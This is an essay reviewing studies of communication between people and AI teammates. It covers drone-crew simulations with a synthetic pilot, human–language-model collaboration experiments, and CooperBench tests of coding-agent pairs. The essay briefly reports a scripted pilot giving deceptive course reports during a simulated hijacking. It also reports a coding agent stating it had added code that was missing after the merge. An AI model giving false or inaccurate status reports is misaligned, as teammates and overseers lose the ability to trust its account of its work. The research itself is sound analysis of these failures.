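The correction needs a lot of hand-labelling because commitments are rare. A random sample of 200 human messages would contain about 20 of them. If the tagger found 12 of those, the 95 percent confidence interval for *s* would run from about 0.36 to 0.81, and the corrected share could be anywhere from 7 to 18 percent. Several of the checks described above used 200 messages or fewer. Researchers can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of labelling if they include extra messages that look like possible commitments and weight the results to match the full corpus. They still need to read some of the messages that the tagger did not label as commitments, because it will have missed some.

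The correction also assumes that the human labels are right, which is doubtful for an act that people disagree about. One safeguard is to run the analysis twice, once counting the disputed messages as commitments and once leaving them out. If the AI makes more commitments either way, the disputed messages aren't responsible for the result.

Other researchers can repeat this test only if the corpus includes each coder's labels, not just the final ones. Those labels also show where coders disagreed, which is where a model is likely to go wrong. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each chatbot reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. Models acting as judges did worse on the replies people disagreed on.

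Disagreement among models also helps show which labels need checking. Li and colleagues' coder checked 50 replies for descriptions of the game board. The coder disagreed with 3 of the 34 labels on which the three models were unanimous, and with the majority label on 9 of the 16 replies where they split. A team with little time for hand-labelling could start with the split cases, but it should also check some of the unanimous ones, because three models can make the same mistake.

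## Flight-crew simulations with an artificial pilot

When people talk differently to an artificial teammate, the cause may be what the machine can do or what they believe about it. Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and their colleagues in Arizona have run experiments relevant to both possibilities. Three teammates fly a simulated drone, and in some of the experiments the pilot is a computer program or a person whom the others believe to be one.

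### Three jobs and one photograph

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a team that uses a drone to photograph a list of targets. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits along it. The pilot controls the drone's heading, speed and altitude. The photographer operates the camera, which works only if the drone is at a suitable height and speed. They communicate by typed messages. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets.

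Each target calls for three steps in order:

1. Information: the navigator tells the pilot about the next target and its restrictions.
2. Negotiation: the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and airspeed.
3. Feedback: the photographer tells the other two whether the photograph is good.

The researchers turn the timing of these steps into a coordination score. If *I*, *N* and *F* are the times of the three steps, the score is (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*). If the information arrives at minute 1, the negotiation happens at minute 2 and the feedback comes at minute 3, the score is 2/1 = 2. If the pilot and photographer negotiate at minute 1 and the information arrives at minute 2, with feedback still at minute 3, the score is 1/2 = 0.5. A score above 1 means that the information came before the negotiation. A team that takes four times as long over every step gets the same score, so the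 score doesn't show how quick the team was.

Typing also affects the counts of pushes and pulls. In an early comparison of voice and text, recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open typed messages. A pilot may therefore ask for the next target just as the navigator is sending it. A coder would count the question as a pull, even though the navigator had anticipated the need.

### A pilot built as a cognitive model

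The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the artificial pilot in ACT-R, a software framework for simulating human memory, perception and action. The model had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It used separate components for understanding language, producing language, flying the drone and tracking the situation.

In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the model averaged 889 points, which Cooke and colleagues compare with an average of 767 for human pilots. With human partners it averaged only 608, so it could evidently fly but had trouble working in a human team.

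Language was one reason. The researchers gave the navigator and photographer sample messages to follow, such as "The next waypoint is TKE. It is a target," and told them to avoid abbreviations and put everything about a waypoint into one message. They also warned that the pilot would probably not recognise "haere" as the waypoint H-area, although Cooke and colleagues list handling misspelled input among the model's strengths.

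### Three kinds of pilot

The main experiment had thirty teams. In ten, the pilot was an ordinary participant, as new to the task as the others. In another ten, the pilot was the model. In the remaining ten, the pilot was a skilled experimenter who asked scripted, well-timed questions to get the right information moving around the team.

| Measure | Model | Ordinary pilot | Skilled pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
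| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Rated quality of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status reports | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about teammates' status, first and last mission | 5.5, 5.8 | 14.2, 7.4 | 17.9, 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

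Teams with the model did not differ significantly from ordinary human teams on the team score, but they were less efficient at each target. Teams with the skilled pilot did best on both measures. Their odds of dealing with a surprise, such as a new target, were also about four times those of ordinary teams.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that the teams with the model did more pulling than pushing, but the counts in the table don't support this. Those teams made nearly 15 status reports and asked fewer than six questions, or about 2.6 reports per question. Averaging the first and last missions gives about 1.8 reports per question for ordinary teams and 1.7 for teams with the skilled pilot. By a measure like the anticipation ratio, the teams with the model would look best at anticipating each other's needs.

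More accurately, they did less of both. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) describes the result this way in its account of the experiment, though its table of findings repeats the earlier conclusion. The clearer signs of trouble are that the teams with the model repeated requests more often and that their questions didn't become less frequent with practice, whereas the other teams' questions did.

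The best teams also asked the most questions, partly because the skilled pilot's script consisted largely of questions. Still, the result suggests that pulling information isn't necessarily a sign of bad teamwork. A well-timed question to the navigator may work as well as having a navigator who needs no prompting. The experiment can't show that the questions caused the better results, because the skilled pilot was also better at flying.

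The coding scheme captures little about commitments because none of its eight categories is for accepting a request or promising to act. "Roger that" counts as positive communication, along with praise and offers of help.

### Does a quiet pilot make a quiet team?

*Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust* (Bhatti, 2021) cites an earlier finding from the same programme that when the artificial pilot stops pushing information, its human teammates stop too. Demir and colleagues use the term "entrainment" for this kind of influence, in which one member changes how the others communicate over time.

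The effect is plausible, but the averages in the table are weak evidence for it. They appear to cover the whole team, so an artificial pilot that volunteers little information would lower them even if the people behaved as usual. The instruction to put everything into one message could also have reduced the number of messages people sent.

The model volunteered too little information partly because of its limited language ability and partly because, as Demir and colleagues explain, it had information about its own task but very little about its teammates' tasks. It could ask for what it needed, but it could not identify in time what the photographer needed. Even with perfect English, a pilot with this gap would still volunteer too little.

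The researchers also measured how regular each team's communication was. They recorded whether each member had sent a message in each minute of a mission, then calculated "determinism", which ranges from 0 percent if the sequences of activity and silence never repeat to 100 percent if they repeat perfectly. Demir and colleagues give one example team of each kind, with determinism of 52 percent with the model, 47 percent with the skilled pilot and 34 percent with the ordinary pilot. They describe the three kinds of team as rigid, moderately stable and unstable, respectively. *Team Coordination and Effectiveness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) reports that performance was best at moderate stability.

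Making a team's communication moderately stable might not improve its results, because the moderately stable teams were the ones with the skilled pilot, who may have caused both the stability and the good results. "Rigid" is slightly misleading, because the high value in the example team with the model came partly from periods when all three members were silent. The measure also doesn't account for the content of messages, so a promise and a refusal sent in the same minute count the same.

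### The same human pilot under two labels

To test the effect of belief separately, the researchers ran twenty teams, each with a human pilot. They told the navigator and photographer in half the teams that the pilot was synthetic, and in the other half that the pilot was a person working elsewhere. The pilots' ability should have been about the same in both groups, so any consistent difference would come from what their teammates were told.

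The results differed little. Team scores averaged 256 with the "synthetic" pilot and 259 with the "human" one, and teams sent 109 and 102 messages per mission, respectively. However, people who had been told that the pilot was synthetic rated it as a better teammate and were more eager to work with it again.

Those teams also made more suggestions, 696 in total against 511, but the difference was far from significant (p = .45). The difference in how suggestions changed over the missions was also not significant at the 5 percent level. Cooke and colleagues interpreted the higher number of suggestions as a need to control the automation.

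Belief may still matter. The experiment was a weak test of it if many people in the "synthetic" group suspected during the missions that the pilot was human. When asked whether they had suspected this at any time, 90 percent said yes. Cooke and colleagues point out that the question was leading, so some people may have begun to suspect only when they read it.

In later analyses of the same twenty teams, Demir and colleagues report that teams with the "synthetic" pilot planned less, handled targets less efficiently and communicated more predictably. The 2016 report had found no significant difference in planning or determinism. The later results would be more convincing if they held up in new teams.

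The two accounts also differ on what the comparison group knew. According to Demir and colleagues, all three members of those teams saw each other when they signed consent forms. If so, the groups differed both in what they believed about the pilot and in whether they had met the pilot.

### A hidden human plays the machine

In later experiments, an experimenter in another room played the artificial pilot, using a script and a limited vocabulary. This method, known as "Wizard of Oz", lets researchers give every team the same failure at a chosen point.

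Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, used it with thirty teams. The first of five missions was routine. The other four included failures such as blank displays, a pilot that did not respond properly to messages, and a hijacking in which the drone flew to an enemy waypoint while the pilot gave deceptive replies.

Bhatti and colleagues write in their abstract that under these degraded conditions, unrequested information and trust both rose between the humans and fell between human and AI. Their results section contradicts the abstract on information, since people also volunteered more of it to the artificial pilot. Bhatti's thesis, which uses the same data, gives the averages for 28 teams in three training groups. Each cell shows the routine mission first and the degraded missions second.

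| Training | Unrequested messages, navigator to pilot | Unrequested messages, navigator to photographer | Photographer's trust in the pilot (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00, 2.17 | 0.60, 1.45 | 3.40, 2.56 |
| Warned that the pilot may malfunction | 0.33, 1.99 | 0.67, 0.74 | 3.23, 3.22 |
| Trained to share information | 2.11, 4.61 | 1.11, 2.17 | 3.25, 3.06 |

Navigators in every group volunteered more information to the pilot in the degraded missions, so the statement in the abstract seems to be a mistake. But the failures may not have caused the increase, because the routine mission always came first and teams in the other experiments also volunteered more as they gained experience.

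The scripted pilot never volunteered information during these missions, yet navigators told it more as time went on. This counts against a strong version of entrainment, in which people stop volunteering information because the machine doesn't volunteer any. A weaker version could still be true, since no comparison group had a pilot that kept volunteering information. The group trained to share information volunteered the most, and it had seen the pilot volunteer information in a practice mission. But its training slides had also explained who had which information, which may have been what helped.

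People volunteered more information to the artificial pilot while generally trusting it less. A navigator may send extra information because they doubt that the pilot will cope, so pushing information is not a sign of trust. Even between the two humans, Bhatti found no significant correlation between pushing and trust within either kind of mission, although a regression that combined the missions showed a positive link under degraded conditions.

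Demir and colleagues also describe an experiment in which twenty teams flew ten missions with a scripted pilot. With practice, the teams overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot's own failures, and they did badly against the hijacking. The hijacking is the hardest case for anyone relying on dialogue-act labels, because a pilot's false report of being on course is labeled a status report, just as a true one is.

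The group's minute-by-minute analysis of 22 teams found that both pushing and pulling rose during failures. Pushes went from 1.09 a minute in normal flight to 1.73 when the pilot itself failed, and pulls from 0.78 to 1.43. Part of the rise in pulls came from the script, because in one failure the pilot repeatedly asked the same question, and the coders counted its messages too.

People who wrote about the scripted pilot more as an object tended to trust it less, but writing to it as a person was not linked to trust. Neither habit was related to team performance. People may use personal language with a machine simply because that is easiest to write.

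### Belief or ability

| Comparison | What differs between the groups |
|---|---|
| Human pilot labelled "synthetic" or "human" | Belief, provided that neither group had met the pilot |
| Model or ordinary human pilot | Belief, language, flying, knowledge of teammates' needs, and instructions for writing messages |
| Skilled or ordinary human pilot | Flying skill and scripted questions |
| Scripted pilot with or without failures | Failures and practice, because the routine mission came first |

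Only the first comparison isolates the effect of belief, and none isolates the effect of limited language. Together, they suggest that the model's ability is a more likely reason than belief for its teams' struggles at targets and repeated requests. Changing the label alone had little effect on scores, while the model had well-documented trouble with language and with what its teammates needed. This is an inference across separate experiments, and it is weaker because people may not have believed the label.

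An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of the pilot's language ability from the effect of believing that the pilot is a machine. A hidden experimenter would play the pilot and fly equally well in every group. Two groups would believe that the pilot was a machine and two that it was a person. Within each pair, one group's pilot would understand ordinary English and the other's only the simple sentences that the model could handle. All four groups would need the same writing instructions, and the pilot would have to volunteer the same information in each, so that the groups differed only in the pilot's language ability and in what they believed about it.

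## Experiments that pair people with language models

The artificial pilot's teammates had to write short, plain sentences because it had trouble with ordinary English. Language models can handle ordinary English, so people no longer have the most obvious reason to talk to a machine differently than to a person. In recent experiments they still do, but many of the differences may be due to how much the model writes, what it can see and what the person stands to gain.

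### More messages, and more of them about the task

The largest experiment, reported in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026), randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Partners had 40 minutes, a chat window and a shared canvas where either could write text, choose a picture or generate one. The agent could do everything a person could except submit an ad. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human until the work was over. The sessions took place in October 2024, though the current version of the paper dates from October 2026.

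Ju and Aral used GPT-4o mini to sort each message into one of six categories, without showing it the surrounding messages. They count messages about content and process as task-oriented, and social and emotional messages as interpersonal. People with an AI partner sent 56 percent more messages than people in human pairs. The task-oriented share of messages was 24 percent higher, and the interpersonal share was 19 percent lower.

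People still seem to be sociable with an AI, even though the interpersonal share of messages is lower. Calculating from the paper's estimates, I get an interpersonal share of about 56 percent with a human partner and 46 percent with an AI, while the average person sent about 22 messages to a human and 35 to an AI. If the shares describe people's own messages, each person sent roughly 16 interpersonal messages to the AI, compared with 13 to a human partner, and nearly twice as many task messages.

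The number of messages the AI sent may explain much of the increase, because participants had more to answer. The dataset contains 182,607 messages, far more than participants would have sent at those averages. The remainder works out at about 90 messages from the AI per session, which is more than two a minute and four times as many as a human partner sent.

Ju and Aral also report that different kinds of talk went with better results in the two kinds of team. For productivity, the evidence is strong only in human pairs, where a rise of ten percentage points in the interpersonal share of talk went with about 0.4 more ads per person. In human-AI teams, the same rise went with about 0.05 fewer ads. Task talk had a similarly weak link with productivity in those teams. In the statistical model, going from no task talk to only task talk corresponds to a gain of half an ad, when the average person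 made nearly six. Task talk was linked somewhat more strongly with quality, as the same change went with a gain of about 0.3 points on a seven-point rating of the text.

These are associations, because the experiment assigned partners, not styles of talk. Both people in a human pair had to confirm each submission, so a pair that finished many ads had many occasions to thank each other or celebrate. Interpersonal talk could therefore result from productivity, much as apologies in the cooking game resulted from burnt dishes.

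People with an AI partner each made 50 percent more ads than people with a human partner, but a pair of humans made nearly eight ads between them, more than one person and an AI did. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much the AI added to what a person would have made without a partner.

The study also does not settle whether people talk differently because they believe their partner is a machine. Afterwards, 94.5 percent of participants with an AI partner identified it correctly, compared with 57.4 percent of those with a human partner. But they answered on a seven-point scale, and Ju and Aral counted the midpoint as believing that the partner was an AI, so someone who had no idea and chose the midpoint would be counted as right about an AI and wrong about a human. People who identified the AI used more task talk with it, but they may have identified it by giving it instructions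 and watching how it responded.

The six categories have no label for commitments or requests, the acts that matter most for predicting behaviour. One of the paper's examples, "I'll work on the headline and you handle the image," contains both. Pairit, the software that Ju and Aral built for the experiment, recorded every keystroke with its time, so a researcher could relabel the messages and check whether people wrote the headlines they had promised.

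When people praised the AI's work, its share of the writing was 6.6 percentage points higher in the three minutes after the praise than in the three minutes before. Praise between people had no significant effect of this kind. Praise may work partly as permission for an AI partner to continue.

### Asking when something is unclear

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied how a person and a model establish that they have understood each other. In their two-player puzzle, the Helper can see a target pattern of four pieces, and the Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, but can't see the target. Forty people solved a practice puzzle and then four more with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, communicating by typed chat. Half of the people were Helpers and half were Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper also got a picture of the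 Worker's board each time the Worker sent a message.

GPT-5.2 gave every message one of four labels:

- presentation, such as "place the red piece at the top";
- clarification, such as "which red piece?";
- repair, which corrects a misunderstanding;
- acceptance, such as "Done. What is next?"

Acceptance here means treating a description as understood, as in Clark and Schaefer's theory. The example is also a status report. A Helper who says "Now place the green piece" both accepts the last move and presents the next, but each message gets only one label, so one of these acts isn't counted.

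Earlier studies of human pairs found that people talk and check more when the Helper can't see the board. Pairs of a person and GPT-4.1 made more mistakes without the shared picture, but they didn't use more words to compensate. When a person was the Helper, both partners clarified and repaired less. Accuracy didn't improve over the four puzzles in either condition, even though the puzzles reused the same pieces.

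The chat logs suggest why people might have stopped checking. One Worker placed a piece and asked "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece, though it could have asked the Worker to describe what was there. In another session, a Helper told the model to rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction for the same piece in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues speculate that people stopped asking because the model didn't build on their questions.

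That is plausible, but the study had no human pairs using the same software. Many of the earlier studies used speech, and people check less often when typing, as Clark and Brennan's account of the pump tutors showed. A simpler reason for the lack of repairs is that a Helper has to notice a mistake before correcting it, and a Helper who can't see the picture usually has no sign that one has occurred.

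The reported significance of the drop is also doubtful. With ten pairs in each group, the Mann-Whitney U statistic can't exceed 100, the product of the group sizes, but the paper reports values of 433 and 612.5. The test must have treated several observations from the same pair as independent, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

People adapted to the model's language more than it adapted to theirs. GPT-4.1 used identification numbers to move pieces, and some Helpers adopted them in instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0". The model kept writing full descriptions, such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", long after a person would have shortened this to "the checkerboard".

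Other research also finds that models check too little. According to Poelitz and colleagues, analyses by Shaikh and colleagues (2024, 2025) found that people and models differ in how often they ask for clarification, and showed that models rarely take the initiative in grounding. People may contribute to the problem too. In an experiment by Corti and Gillespie (2016), which the benchmark paper also cites, people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

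### A coach that can't tell when you are stuck

People sometimes keep asking questions when a model fails to check. The software coaching sessions that Chen and colleagues labelled include 36 from a live test in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash coached ten learners. The table compares these with the 72 sessions in which human experts taught novices. Each figure is a share of that speaker's utterances.

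| Act | Human coach | AI coach | Learner with human coach | Learner with AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 37% | 63% | – | – |
| Giving information | 29% | 14% | 9% | 20% |
| Asking a question | 7% | 2% | 13% | 29% |

The AI coach gave more instructions and asked fewer questions than human coaches did. Learners' status reports made up twice as large a share of their talk with the AI coach, because it didn't reliably follow what was happening on the screen. One learner reported having to say "I'm done" before it would move on. A measure that rewards unrequested information would score these learners as better teammates than the ones with human coaches, who had less need to say where they were in the task.

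The researchers found 294 breakdowns in the 3,241 turns of these sessions. In 122 the model misread the screen, in 93 it repeated an instruction that hadn't worked, and in 79 it gave too little help finding a button or menu. In one case, the model kept telling a learner to click a button that didn't exist.

Fifteen software experts compared single utterances by human coaches with ones that the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro produced for the same moment, and rated them about equally relevant and correct. The models seem to have trouble over a series of turns, when an instruction fails and the coach has to find out why. An evaluation that scores each message separately would largely miss this problem.

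Learners did much worse with the AI coach, finishing 9 of 36 tutorials, while those with human coaches finished all 72. Average progress on matched tasks rose from 13 percent before the tutorial to 45 percent after it with the AI, and from 33 to 88 percent with a human.

Chen and colleagues recruited the two groups separately, and the starting scores suggest that the AI's learners knew less to begin with. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap in learning, because human-coached learners gained about 82 percent of what they had left to learn, while the AI's learners gained about 37 percent. The coaching also differed in ways other than talk. Human coaches could draw on the learner's screen, and did so during 27 percent of their utterances, but the AI could not. The AI also offered unprompted advice only every 20 seconds.

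The paper reports that learners improved more if their coaches diagnosed more errors (a correlation of 0.69 across 30 participants). This figure pools the 20 learners who had human coaches with the ten who had the AI. If human coaches diagnose more errors than the AI and also teach better for other reasons, the pooled data would show a correlation even if diagnosis had no effect within either group. A correlation for the human coaches alone would be more informative.

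People asked more questions in the coaching sessions but fewer in the puzzle, perhaps because misunderstandings had different consequences. A learner who can't find a menu is stuck and has to speak up, whereas a pair doing the puzzle without a shared view can put the wrong piece down, agree that they have finished and move on. If this explanation is right, models that don't check for misunderstandings will do the most harm in tasks where mistakes stay hidden, because people won't check either.

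### Promises when breaking them pays

In all these tasks, both partners wanted the same result. Ben has no reason to leave valve four open after promising Ana that he'll close it, so if he doesn't close it, he probably forgot or couldn't. In a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly conflict, a player may gain by making a promise and breaking it. Players then have to use messages to persuade as well as inform.

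In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. They get 30 points each if both cooperate and 17 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 37 and the other gets nothing. After every round there is an 80 percent chance of another.

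Defecting earns more in a single round, but the chance of further rounds can make cooperation worthwhile. If a partner cooperates until the first defection and never again, cooperating throughout earns an average of 30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150 points. Defecting from the start earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later round, for an average of 37 + 0.8 × 17 / (1 − 0.8) = 105. A player who expects this kind of partner therefore does better by cooperating, and talking is one way to create that expectation.

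Three groups knew they were playing against GPT-5.2. The group that couldn't chat cooperated in 49 percent of rounds, the group that could chat before each game in 84 percent, and the group that could chat before every round in 85 percent. A fourth group played other people, with chat before every round, and cooperated in 76 percent. The difference between the two groups that could chat before every round narrowly missed significance (p = .051) and had shrunk to three points by the last three games.

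A rule-based program, checked against two human coders, labelled the messages. The table gives the percentage of chats in which a person's own messages contained each type of content.

| Content of the person's messages | AI partner, chat every round | Human partner, chat every round | AI partner, chat before the game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment or promise | 27.1 | 45.2 | 39.0 |
| Acceptance of a proposal | 18.8 | 17.7 | 38.2 |
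| Proposal to cooperate | 35.2 | 19.5 | 45.8 |
| Question about strategy | 30.2 | 16.7 | 34.1 |
| Reasoning about payoffs | 13.8 | 5.5 | 32.4 |
| Talk about credibility | 12.1 | 2.3 | 15.4 |
| Social or emotional talk | 19.1 | 8.9 | 17.7 |

The paper reports that acceptances changed significantly with the partner but commitments didn't. However, its regression compares the second column of figures with the third, so it mixes the effect of the partner with the effect of when people could chat. In the first two columns, where both groups could chat before every round, people instead accepted proposals about equally often with either partner but made commitments far more often to a human. The paper doesn't test that difference.

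Even this comparison has flaws. The groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, and the human pairs played in Birmingham. People had 120 seconds to chat with GPT-5.2, to allow for its response time, but only 40 seconds to chat with each other. Messages between people had a median length of two words, and a player in a hurry is more likely to type a quick promise than to discuss payoffs. The message analysis lists 66 participants in the human pairs, although only 54 took part, so it may have linked some messages to the wrong people.

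Social talk took up a larger share of chats with the AI than of chats with people, the opposite of what the advertising experiment found. The short chat window may have reduced pleasantries between human players. Together, the two studies give little support to a general rule that people are less sociable with machines.

This game is unusually good for testing whether promises predict actions, because the computer records every choice right after the chat. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only half the time. Their breakdown by speaker shows that this result mostly describes GPT-5.2, which made about 510 of the 520 conditional offers to cooperate and 544 of the 558 threats when there was chat before every round.

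The figure for threats may also understate how often they were carried out. It covers cases where the partner had defected in the previous round, and it counts a threat as carried out only if the speaker then defected. If the model responded to a defection by writing that it would cooperate now and defect if the partner defected again, cooperating would be consistent with its threat but would count as a failure to carry it out.

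The clearest evidence on promises by people comes from the human pairs. Players cooperated after 84.6 percent of the messages that contained a commitment and about 78 percent of those that didn't, a difference that was not significant. So in this game, knowing that a person had made a commitment did little to help predict what they would do. Most people cooperated anyway, and the commitment label also covers announcements of a plan to defect. The label might be more useful for prediction where cooperation is less common.

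### When an AI joins a group

Experiments that pair one person with one model can't show how people talk to each other once an AI is on the team. Riedl et al. (2024) argue that group members who use the same names for things find it easier to keep their attention on the same task and to feel that they understand each other. An AI that introduces its own terms could affect both, even if people rarely talk to it. The identification numbers in the puzzle show how readily people can adopt a model's terms.

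*When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) found no significant association between software teams' use of AI and how often their members coordinated with each other. Teams that used more AI also had less fragmented communication and fewer unhealthy interactions, which the paper interprets as a sign that AI complements human communication instead of replacing it. It could equally be that well-organised teams find it easier to adopt AI. Using AI also doesn't necessarily mean having it in the conversation as a teammate, so the result is weak evidence of how a talkative agent would affect a meeting.

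Studies that follow teams over time could help if they measure the right acts. *Out of sync* (2026) followed student teams with an AI teammate for five weeks, and its measures included the share of each speaker's words that expressed assent. This count treats "okay, I'll do it" and "okay, I see" alike, so it can't show whether people made fewer commitments to each other. After the first session, the researchers also changed how the agent decided when to speak, so any difference between the first week and later ones could come from that change or from growing familiarity.

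### Which differences may have gone with newer models

The models in these experiments range from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, and their developers have since replaced all of them. Failures of memory and vision are the most likely to have become less common. In the puzzle experiment, GPT-4.1 forgot a rotated piece, and Poelitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to that model. Better models should make this mistake less often, but that is a guess, because nobody appears to have repeated the puzzle with a current model.

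The vision problem lasted at least into early 2026. Chen and colleagues had six models write the coach's next utterance in recorded sessions, with and without images of the screen. Removing the images made little difference for most models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's utterances scored 41.4 out of 100 for similarity to the human coach's when it had the images and 41.9 when it didn't. It relied almost entirely on the dialogue, which is unlikely to reveal a mistake the learner hasn't noticed.

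The tendency to instruct may be harder to remove. It appeared in all six models, from five companies, and offering them a list of coaching methods barely changed their behaviour. Chen and colleagues conclude that further training will probably be necessary. Giving many instructions isn't always a fault, though. Both studies found more directive talk, but in the advertising teams it came from people directing the AI, and in the coaching sessions it came from the AI directing people. The coach's instructions were a problem because it seldom asked whether they had worked.

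Newer models still vary widely as teammates. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests recent models in simulated teamwork. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 82.2, while Claude Haiku 5.5, which is much cheaper to run, scored 51.7. One failure it describes is an agent never mentioning a problem in front of it, such as a teammate who needs help but doesn't say so. This resembles the coach's failure to notice that a learner was stuck.

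In another failure, the agent pointed out a problem but then went along with what its teammate was pushing for. A coder might well label the agent's message a rejection, and anyone relying on that label would expect the agent to keep objecting.

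## Tests of language-model agents working with each other

Researchers can most easily check an agent's messages against its actions when both teammates are agents writing software. The code shows what each agent did, and automated tests show whether the result works.

### Two features in one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) contains 652 tasks of this kind, set in 12 open-source software libraries. Each task has two features to add to the same code. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. The researchers checked that one version of the code can contain both features, but the reference solutions conflict in 77 percent of the tasks.

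Each agent sees only its own feature's description and works in its own copy of the code, which its partner can't open. The agents can send each other free-form messages, which appear in the recipient's input at its next step. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

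The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by five models from 2025. The last two columns show results with an ordinary merge, which fails when both agents have changed the same passage. The two columns before them show results with added repair steps, which keep both versions of the passage or use a small trained model to resolve the conflict.

| Model | One agent | Two, no messages | Two, with messages | Two, no messages, ordinary merge | Two, with messages, ordinary merge |
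|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 14 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 27 | 26 | 12 | 17 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22 | 15 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Khatua and colleagues put the loss from working in pairs at 30 percent in one place and around 50 percent in another. Their counts for all five models give a loss of 46 percent.

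Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but did not significantly raise success. The last two columns help explain why. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 and Claude solved more tasks when they could talk, but the repair steps then fixed so many conflicts in the silent pairs' code that this advantage disappeared. Messages seem to have prevented conflicts that software could fix afterwards, so a team without that software would have had more reason to talk.

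Success also fell as the number of agents rose, from 68.6 percent with two to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four, in a small experiment with 46 tasks. Some of this drop is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to pass. If features passed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result (the square root of 0.686, or 0.83), three would all pass 57 percent of the time and four 47 percent. The observed rates are lower, so the extra agents do seem to have interfered with each other's work.

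### What the agents talked about

The agents spent up to 20 percent of their steps on messages, which were split about evenly among plans, questions and updates. Of the runs where an agent sent a plan in the first turn, 29.4 percent ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5 percent of the others. Runs without conflicts also had more plans per question (2.04 versus 1.31) and mentioned specific line numbers more often.

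The result for first-turn plans is the strongest of these, because a later conflict can't have caused the plan. Questions are harder to interpret because, like the apologies in the cooking game, they may be a response to trouble. Even the first-turn result may partly reflect differences between models, since stronger models may be more likely to open with a plan. Khatua and colleagues found the result at seven of eight levels of difficulty, but they don't break it down by model.

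The prompt also shaped what the agents said by instructing them to share their approach early, give exact line ranges and send a final status update before stopping. Some of the plans and updates therefore show that the agents followed instructions, and are only weak evidence of how they would choose to coordinate.

### Where to edit and what to build

To explain why fewer conflicts didn't bring more success, Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination (agreeing on who edits which lines) from semantic coordination (agreeing on what the code should do). Their example comes from Jinja, a library that fills templates with data. Its "groupby" filter groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different groups. The other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same few lines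 of code.

The agents exchanged ten messages, totalling over 3,000 words, almost all about files and line numbers. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added the first agent's option to its own copy, then reported that the option was on by default. The first agent had mentioned that the option should be off, but neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the task failed.

Khatua and colleagues write that the agents never discussed the default value. But the second agent's report contained the wrong value, so the first agent could have caught the mistake. In effect, the second agent read the instruction back incorrectly, and the first did not correct it.

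Here too, the prompt may be partly responsible. It included repeated instructions to prevent merge conflicts by dividing files into separate line ranges, but none to agree on what the code should do. The instructions to divide files also weaken a more hopeful finding from Khatua and colleagues, who report that agents in some successful runs divided up the code without any prompting.

### A broken promise and an unanswered question

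Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause. In 42 percent, an agent acted as if its partner weren't doing work the partner had clearly announced (wrong expectations). In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or the pair never set up an agreement that either could check (broken commitments). In 26 percent, the agents failed to share information or answer each other (poor communication).

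The 32 percent is a share of failures, not of all the promises agents made. Nobody counted the promises that agents kept, or those they broke in runs that still succeeded. With only 50 runs, the true share could be from about 21 to 46 percent, and the order of the three causes is also uncertain. The paper doesn't report whether readers agreed on the causes.

In one run, an agent promised to add two parameters, fallback_processor and max_batch_size, to the code that creates an object. It later reported that it had added both on line 26. After the merge, only fallback_processor was there, and the tests crashed when they tried to use max_batch_size. An annotator would rightly label the first message a commitment and the second a status report, whether or not the code was there. The agent's partner couldn't check, because it couldn't open the other agent's copy of the code.

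The published example shows only the merged code, so the agent may have kept its promise by writing the missing parameter, only for the merge to drop it. To count kept promises, a researcher would need to check the agent's own copy from before the merge.

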